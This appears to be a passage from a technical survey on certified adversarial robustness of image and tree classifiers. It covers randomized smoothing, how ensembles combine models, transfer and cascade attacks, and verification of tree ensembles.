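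On CIFAR-10, a different approach now certifies far more images at small radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, its method runs 9 to 12 times faster than smoothing with diffusion models but has lower certified accuracy.

Certification is slow because every noisy copy requires a separate run of the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, but only 0.15 seconds to predict its class with 100. With 10,000 copies on a newer graphics processor, certifying an input took 14 seconds with ordinary smoothing and 23 with dual smoothing. The basic procedure has hardly changed. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses 100 copies to choose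 the class and 10,000 to estimate its probability, with the same 0.1% error rate.

Several new methods replace most of the sampling with an approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as locally linear and reports certification almost ten times as fast. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the class probabilities under noise, then uses calibration examples to convert its predictions into radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation but have only "marginal" guarantees, which limit the error rate across randomly drawn inputs. This is weaker than Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, which holds for each input separately. An attacker who can choose the original input could look for one with a false certificate.

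### Perturbations of every pixel

Smoothing with normal noise guarantees robustness in the L2 norm, while most of the networks in earlier sections face attackers who can change every pixel by up to ε. Salman and colleagues convert the L2 guarantee into one against these attackers. If each of d input values changes by at most ε, the L2 norm of the change is at most ε√d, so a certified L2 radius of R covers all such changes when ε is at most R/√d.

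For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 is enough for ε = 2/255. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the test images at that level, slightly more than the 66.04% for the best MTL-IBP network in VNN-COMP 2026. However, the smoothed model probably had extra training data, and its certificates have a small chance of error. At ε = 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. Salman and colleagues' best models certify only about 25% of images at a radius of 1.75, while interval training certifies 35% and SortNet 40% at ε = 8/255.

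An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers changing every value by only a third of a brightness step. Other kinds of noise may not help much. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) cites a result that smoothing suffers from the curse of dimensionality for a large family of noise distributions.

Higher resolution doesn't have to make the guarantee worse, however. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice as much noise, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The certified L2 radius then doubles. Since √d doubles too, the guaranteed change per pixel stays the same.

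## Ensembles: attacking and certifying several models at once

An ensemble runs several models on the same input, whereas randomized smoothing runs one model on many noisy copies of it. The hope is that an adversarial example for one model won't fool the others. Whether this helps depends on how the ensemble combines the models' outputs into one answer, which also determines what an attack has to find and what a verifier has to prove.

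### Four ways to combine models

Four rules are common:

- Averaging: the ensemble averages each class's scores over all models and returns the class with the highest average.
- Voting: each model votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins.
- Cascade: the ensemble tries the models in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that passes a test, such as a proof that it is robust at that input.
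- Random choice: the ensemble picks one model at random for each query.

Two simple models show how much the rule matters. Both take the same input x, which starts at 0, and an attacker can move it anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. The first model has the margin 1 − 2x, so it errs when x is above 0.5. The second has the margin 1 + 2x, so it errs when x is below −0.5. Each model has adversarial examples, but no single input makes both err.

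The average of the two margins is 1 for every x, so averaging makes the ensemble robust. Voting produces a tie wherever one model errs, and breaking the tie would take a third model. Choosing a model at random gives the right answer only half the time when x is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This is still better than using either model alone, because an attacker can make a single known model err every time. A cascade's result depends on the test for moving on to the next model.

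The correct attack also depends on the rule. Here the average margin is flat, so a gradient attack on it stays where it started and finds no error. That result is right for the averaging ensemble but wrong for random choice, where moving x to 0.6 cuts the accuracy in half.

### Which certificates carry over to the ensemble

The table shows what a verifier's proofs about individual models imply for an ensemble that weights those models equally. All the proofs concern the same original input, the same perturbation set and that input's correct class.

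| Proved robust | Averaging | Voting | Cascade | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every model | robust | robust | robust | always right |
| more than half | no guarantee | robust | no guarantee | right more than half the time |
| one of several | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee | right at least as often as it picks that model |

Certifying an ensemble that averages its models' scores requires a proof for every model, because a single model with very large scores can outweigh all the others. If the models vote instead, proofs for a majority of them are enough, since each model counts only once.

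An ensemble that averages its models can be robust even when none of them is, as the two-model example shows. The same is true of voting. If three models err in three separate parts of the perturbation set, at least two of them vote correctly at every point. Random choice is the exception, since it is always right only if every model it might pick is robust.

### Attacking several models to fool another

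Attackers can use ensembles as well. An attacker who can't see the target network's weights can attack a substitute instead. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked several substitutes at once, reasoning that an image that fools many models is more likely to fool another.

Liu and colleagues, who introduced this attack, downloaded five existing ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and state that they did not query the target to build a substitute. The attack therefore needs less access than Dreossi and colleagues suggest when they write that it trains several networks on data collected by querying the target.

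To make an image x′ look like a chosen wrong label k, the attack minimizes

−log( average over the models of P(k | x′) ),

where P(k | x′) is the probability a model gives to label k. The full formula also has a penalty for distance, but they set its weight to zero and limited the change through the number and size of the steps. They took 100 images that all five models classified correctly, attacked four models together, and tested the results on the fifth. The table compares this with attacks on one model.

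| Result on a model that the attack did not use | Attack on one model | Attack on four models |
|---|---|---|
| still correct, when any wrong label counts | 5% to 39% | 0% to 6% |
| gives the chosen wrong label | 0% to 4% | 11% to 46% |

Attacks using one substitute model could already fool an unseen model fairly easily, but making it return a chosen wrong label was close to impossible until the attack used several substitutes. The ensemble attack made large changes, with a root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, of about 17 when any wrong label counted and about 30 when the attacker chose the label. An attacker limited to ε = 8/255 can't change any value by more than 8 on that scale, so these results don't carry over to the smaller perturbation sets that verifiers usually consider.

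The attack on four models also often failed on at least one of those four. When ResNet-152 was the unseen model, VGG-16 gave the attacked images the chosen label 97% of the time, but ResNet-50 did so only 70% of the time. The loss falls as the models' average probability for the chosen label rises, and a few confident models can make that average high even when another model predicts a different label.

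Liu and colleagues then sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Among the images made with a chosen wrong label, Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 76% of those from the ensemble attack and 57% of those made on VGG-16 alone. Its labels were close to the chosen one for 18% of the ensemble images and 2% of the VGG-16 images. People judged these matches by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

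The gradients of the five models were almost at right angles to one another, so the transfer doesn't come from the models sharing a most damaging direction. But in the slices of input space that Liu and colleagues plotted, the models' boundaries around the correct class lay close together. A large enough step across one boundary is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to cross the others.

### Searching for disagreement

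Models that differ can also help testers, because a disagreement reveals an error without anyone having to label the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, built a testing tool on this idea. It starts from an input to which all the models give the same class c, picks one model j at random, and changes the input by gradient steps to increase

(sum of the other models' probabilities for c) − λ1 · (model j's probability for c) + λ2 · (output of a neuron that no test has activated yet).

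The constants λ1 and λ2 balance the terms. The last term encourages variety, since a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault. Pei and colleagues measure this variety with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input has pushed above a threshold.

On the two simple models above, this search succeeds, while an attack on the average margin fails. If the search picks the first model, it increases x, which lowers that model's probability for the correct class and raises the second model's. Once x passes 0.5, the two models disagree.

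The tool also allows only realistic changes. For images, these are making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering one rectangle, or adding small dark patches that resemble dirt on the lens. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left, but on a slightly darker version of the picture it turned right, into the guardrail.

Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on three networks for each of five datasets, which included photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. On a laptop, it took about a second on average to generate an input that exposed an error. These inputs achieved 33.2% higher neuron coverage than the same number of ordinary adversarial examples, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%.

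If an input has only one correct label, disagreement between models proves that at least one is wrong, though not which one. Agreement proves much less, since all the models may make the same mistake. The transfer results suggest that shared mistakes are common, because most images that fooled one ImageNet model also fooled the others. The VNN-LIB 2.0 language lets a query refer to several networks, so a verifier could prove that the models agree on every input in a perturbation set, but that proof would not rule out shared mistakes.

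### Choosing a model at random

Choosing one model at random for each query is an attractive defense because it takes no more computation than running a single network. Pinot and colleagues proposed a defense of this kind, boosted adversarial training, in 2020. They train one network against PGD, train a second on adversarial examples for the first, and pick between them at random. Their tests suggested a gain of about 15 percentage points in robust accuracy over a single adversarially trained network.

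*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that the gain came from a flaw in the attack. The usual way to attack a random classifier is to raise its average loss, as in expectation over transformation. With two models, this average is easy to compute exactly, without sampling. The flaw is that the input with the highest average loss may fool neither model.

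For example, suppose two models have the margins 1 − 2·x1 and 1 − 2·x2, and an attack can move the input up to 0.6 in any direction from (0, 0). An attack on the average loss moves diagonally to about (0.42, 0.42), where both margins are 0.15 and both models are still right. The average loss there is 0.62. At (0.6, 0) it is only 0.56, but the first model is wrong, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. More steps or restarts don't help, because the average loss is highest at the diagonal point.

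Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, targets the ensemble's expected accuracy directly. It goes through the models in order of how often the ensemble picks them. For each one, it approximates the model as linear near the current input, finds the closest boundary, and adjusts the current perturbation toward it. It keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen, then repeats the process. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists if all the models are linear binary classifiers that classify the original input correctly, but the proof does not extend to deep networks.

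The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | Single network, PGD | Random pair, attack on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

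Under ARC, every random pair in the table is less robust than the single network. The two columns use different attacks, which could skew the comparison, but a test using only ARC leads to the same conclusion. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the ensemble picked its first network, and accuracy was always highest when it picked that network every time, which amounts to dropping the second.

They also tried three networks from DVERGE, a method that trains models to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others but none made for itself. When the ensemble picked one of the three at random, accuracy was 43.36% under the attack on the average loss and 14.88% under ARC. Low transfer between models therefore doesn't make random choice safe, because an attacker can target one model and succeed whenever the ensemble picks it.

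ARC's figures are only upper bounds. They disprove the gains claimed for these ensembles, but they don't show that random choice can never help, and it does help in the example with margins 1 − 2x and 1 + 2x.

### Verifying an averaging ensemble as one network

If an ensemble averages scores, we can combine its networks into one larger network by placing them side by side and adding a final layer that computes the average. A verifier can treat this network like any other. Mangal, Wang and colleagues note in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) that earlier work certified averaging ensembles this way, using interval bounds or randomized smoothing.

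Verifying the whole ensemble can prove more than verifying each network separately. In the first example, the lowest margin of each model is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so averaging the two separate bounds gives −0.6, which doesn't prove robustness. Interval bounds on the combined network give the same result because they don't capture that both models receive the same x. Linear bounds like CROWN's are written in terms of x, so −2x and +2x cancel, leaving the exact margin of 1.

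The combined network is larger than any of its members, which can make a complete search much harder, though relaxations remain fast. If two networks each have 100 unstable ReLUs, each has up to 2^100 on-off patterns, and the combined network has up to 2^200.

### Exact answers for ensembles of decision trees

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether pixel 40 is darker than 0.3, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Random forests and boosted trees, two of the most widely used models for tabular data, add up the numbers from many trees and use the sign of the total to choose between two classes. The total is constant within small regions and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't work.

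*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that finding an input for which a tree ensemble's output has a given sign is NP-complete. The proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula into one tree. The paper also found the nearest adversarial example exactly with a mixed-integer program, using 0-1 variables for the answers to the questions in the trees instead of for ReLUs.

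They tested seven models that tell handwritten twos from sixes, using 100 images that all the models classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, but they were the least robust under all four distance measures. Part of the gap between the trees and the neural network could come from how the distances were calculated. The trees' distances are exact minimums, while the neural network's come from an attack and may be too large.

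Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a new set of 1,000 trees, adding adversarial examples that changed up to 28 pixels in each round. An attacker had to change more pixels to fool this model than to fool any other model tested. But the other three distances, which depend on how much each pixel changes, became smaller. The exact distances were also much harder to compute for this model. The solver had not finished after a day, so the published distances are the best it had found within an hour and are only upper bounds.

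*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a faster way to compute lower bounds on the distance. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box containing the inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf. For a single tree, a verifier only has to measure the distance to each box with the wrong label, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. With several trees, an input falls in one leaf of each, so the boxes of those leaves must all overlap.

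Consider two trees and an input x that starts at 0 and can move by up to 0.5. The first tree gives −1 if x is above 0.3 and +2 otherwise. The second gives −1 if x is below −0.2 and +2 otherwise. No x is both above 0.3 and below −0.2, so the lowest total the trees can reach is 1, and the ensemble is robust. Adding each tree's worst value separately gives −2, which wrongly suggests an error.

Chen and colleagues represent the leaves as nodes in a graph and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes share a common point. An achievable combination is therefore a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all connected to each other. Listing every such set takes exponential time in general, so the method merges trees in small groups, keeps only the combinations possible within each group, and adds up the worst value from each group. Larger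 groups give a tighter bound, and merging all the trees gives the exact answer.

The table shows the average distance to the nearest adversarial example for boosted trees, with pixel values and other features scaled from 0 to 1. The attack, by Cheng and colleagues, needs only the model's final label.

| Model | Distance found by attack | Exact distance | Proven lower bound | Time, exact | Time, lower bound |
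|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5 s |
| Digits, robust training | 0.367 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 615 s | 13 s |
| Clothing, robust training | 0.153 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 41 min | 18 s |
| Particle collisions, ordinary training | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

The lower bounds are much closer to the exact distances than the attack's distances are. For ordinary digit trees, the attack's distance is more than six times the true one, whereas on the small neural networks of Carlini and colleagues, a gradient attack came within about 12% of the true distance on average. The ratios for trees are approximate because the exact averages cover only 50 inputs and the other averages cover 500. Still, they suggest that for trees, the failure of this type of attack is very weak evidence of robustness.

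### Smoothing an ensemble

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, including an ensemble. In 2021 Horváth and colleagues proposed using an ensemble because averaging the models' scores reduces the random variation that the noise causes in them.

Suppose a two-class network's margin over noisy copies of an input is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The network is then right on 84% of the copies, and with noise of σ = 0.5 its certified radius is 0.5. Averaging four such networks whose variations are independent halves the standard deviation, so the ensemble is right on 98% of the copies and the radius doubles to 1. The gain is smaller if the networks respond similarly to the same noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between their variations, the radius rises only to 0.63.

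In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) try to increase these differences by training each network with a different amount of noise, between 50% and 150% of a base value. The networks also learn from a teacher network's softened class probabilities instead of plain labels.

CEAR combines the networks in two ways. The first takes the weighted average of their class probabilities, with more weight for networks that had a higher certified accuracy on validation images. The second takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the probability vectors, so one network with a very wrong output can't dominate the result. If three networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the plain average is 0.4 and the answer is wrong, but the geometric median is 0.6 and the answer is right.

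To certify an input, the algorithm treats the ensemble as the base classifier and samples noisy copies as usual. Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. But every noisy copy has to go through every network, so an ensemble of five takes five times as long to certify as one network.

CEAR also adds noise when the ensemble is in use, partly to make its gradients less useful to an attacker. This may hinder attacks without making the ensemble more robust, so only the certificate is evidence of robustness. Sadig and colleagues themselves cite the false sense of security that defenses that obscure gradients have created.

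### Why a model's certificate doesn't cover a cascade

Cascades seemed to be an easy way to certify more inputs, namely every input that at least one of several networks can certify. In the version that Wong and colleagues built in 2018, each network has a sound verifier. The cascade returns the answer of the first network whose verifier can prove it robust at the given input, and reports that answer as certified. If no proof succeeds, it returns the last network's answer without a certificate.

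Mangal and colleagues show that these certificates are unsound, even when every verifier in the cascade is sound. The two models with margins 1 − 2x and 1 + 2x illustrate the problem. Suppose the attacker can change x by at most 0.2, and the cascade tries the first model first. That model's boundary is at 0.5, so it is robust and certified only where x is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and above 0.7 it is certified for the wrong class.

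The original input is x = 0.6. This is too close to the first model's boundary for a certificate, so the cascade moves on to the second model. The second model classifies x correctly, and its boundary is far away at −0.5, so the cascade returns a certified correct answer. The attacker then moves x to 0.75, which is within the limit. The first model is now certified for the wrong class, and the cascade returns that class without running the second model.

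The second model's certificate remains true, because that model is correct at 0.75. But the certificate covers only the second model, and the attacker has changed which model gives the answer. By contrast, trying several sound verifiers in turn on a single model is safe, because they all prove statements about the same function.

### The cascade attack

Mangal and colleagues turned this argument into an attack, CasA. Suppose the cascade returns class y on the original input. For each network that gives a different class on that input, the attack searches for an allowed input where that network has a certificate and no earlier network does. For the last network in the cascade, it searches for an allowed input where no earlier network has a certificate and the last one gives a class other than y. The last network doesn't need a certificate, because the cascade falls back on it when no network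 has one.

CasA can ignore any other network that already gives y on the original input. Such a network can't be certified for another class at a nearby point, because that certificate would also cover the original input, where the network gives y. The same reasoning provides a sound test for a cascade. If all the networks give the same class on the original input and the last one is certified there, the cascade is robust.

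The attack uses PGD with 100 steps. Running the real verifiers at every step would take too long, so the attack instead raises the score of the network the attacker wants the cascade to use and pushes the earlier networks toward giving every class the same probability. On one digit-classification cascade, this shortcut took 0.06 minutes per batch and reduced accuracy to 7.67%. With the real verifiers, the attack took 4.34 minutes and reduced accuracy to 4.93%.

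Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 of Wong and colleagues' cascades, each made up of two to seven networks. The table shows five of them. The radii in the last row use the L2 norm, and those in the other rows use the L∞ norm.

| Cascade | Radius | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed as certified | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small networks | 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
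| Digits, large networks | 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, large networks | 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, small networks | 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, large networks | 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

In the first row, the attack found an adversarial example for 88.71% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and reported as certified. For the CIFAR-10 cascades, the share was about 3% to 18%. Each of these examples proves that a certificate was false, so the cascades' published certified accuracies are invalid.

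Mangal and colleagues also conclude that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always" lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network. Their results support this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all seven for handwritten digits. These seven cascades are definitely less robust than their best single networks. For the other eight, including all the CIFAR-10 cascades, the accuracy under attack is higher than the single network's certified accuracy. But accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the cascade's robustness, so the results don't show which is more robust.

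### A sound replacement by weighted voting

In place of the cascade, Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote. The ensemble returns the class with the most votes, and it reports a certificate only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

A certified network can't change its vote anywhere within the radius. In the worst case, all the uncertified networks vote for the strongest rival. If the winner's certified votes outnumber the rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified ones, no allowed input can change the outcome. For example, suppose five networks have equal votes, with three certified for the winner, one certified for a rival and one uncertified. The rival can get at most two votes, so the winner can't lose.

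Such a vote can certify more inputs than any of its members. Mangal and colleagues imagine three networks that are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs, with exactly two of them correct and certified on each of 75 inputs. The vote then has a certified accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for each network.

In practice this did not happen. On Wong and colleagues' networks, a vote with equal weights certified between 0.01% and 27% of the images. These rates were low because each later network was trained only on inputs that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so hardly any input had two certified votes. When Mangal and colleagues let an optimizer choose the weights, it usually gave more than 99% of the weight to one network. The certified accuracy then matched that of the best single network in 14 of 15 cases and was lower in the other.

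Mangal and colleagues also trained three networks independently on the full training data for each of eight settings. These networks overlapped too much, and neither form of voting beat the best single network in any setting. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the equal vote certified 43.48% of images and the best network certified 46.43%. Voting repairs the proof, but here it lost the gain that made cascades attractive. They leave the problem of designing networks with the right amount of overlap to future work.

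### Ensembles of attacks

Combining attacks on one model is much simpler than combining models. An adversarial example is valid no matter which attack found it, so an ensemble of attacks can keep the best result for each input. Adding a weak attack wastes time but can't make the result worse.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: two forms of PGD that choose their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the closest adversarial example, and the random-patch attack Square. The settings are the same for every model, which makes results comparable and prevents researchers from choosing a weak attack for their own defense. But a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one design, just as the attacks on average loss missed weaknesses in random ensembles.

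In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticize AutoAttack for testing only one radius at a time and not letting users adjust its running time. They instead combine attacks that look for the smallest perturbation. If one attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.7 and 0.4 for two images, and another finds them at 0.5 and 0.6, the ensemble records the smaller distance for each image, 0.5 and 0.4. They use these distances to compute robust accuracy at every radius.

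A greedy algorithm chooses the attacks from a large pool. It scores each selection by how close the result comes to that of running the entire pool, and repeatedly gives more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack improves this score most per query. Some attacks need only 100 or 200 queries, because further queries rarely improve their results.

The L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defenses not used in the selection, with a budget of 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The L1 ensemble did so on 8 defenses with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. For the L∞ norm, the best result was 10 of 13. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's L2 rankings.

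A perfect score on their measure means only that the selected attacks do as well as the whole pool. The smallest of several upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example is still an upper bound. A larger pool can lower it, but measuring how far it is from the true distance requires an exact solver or a verifier's lower bound.
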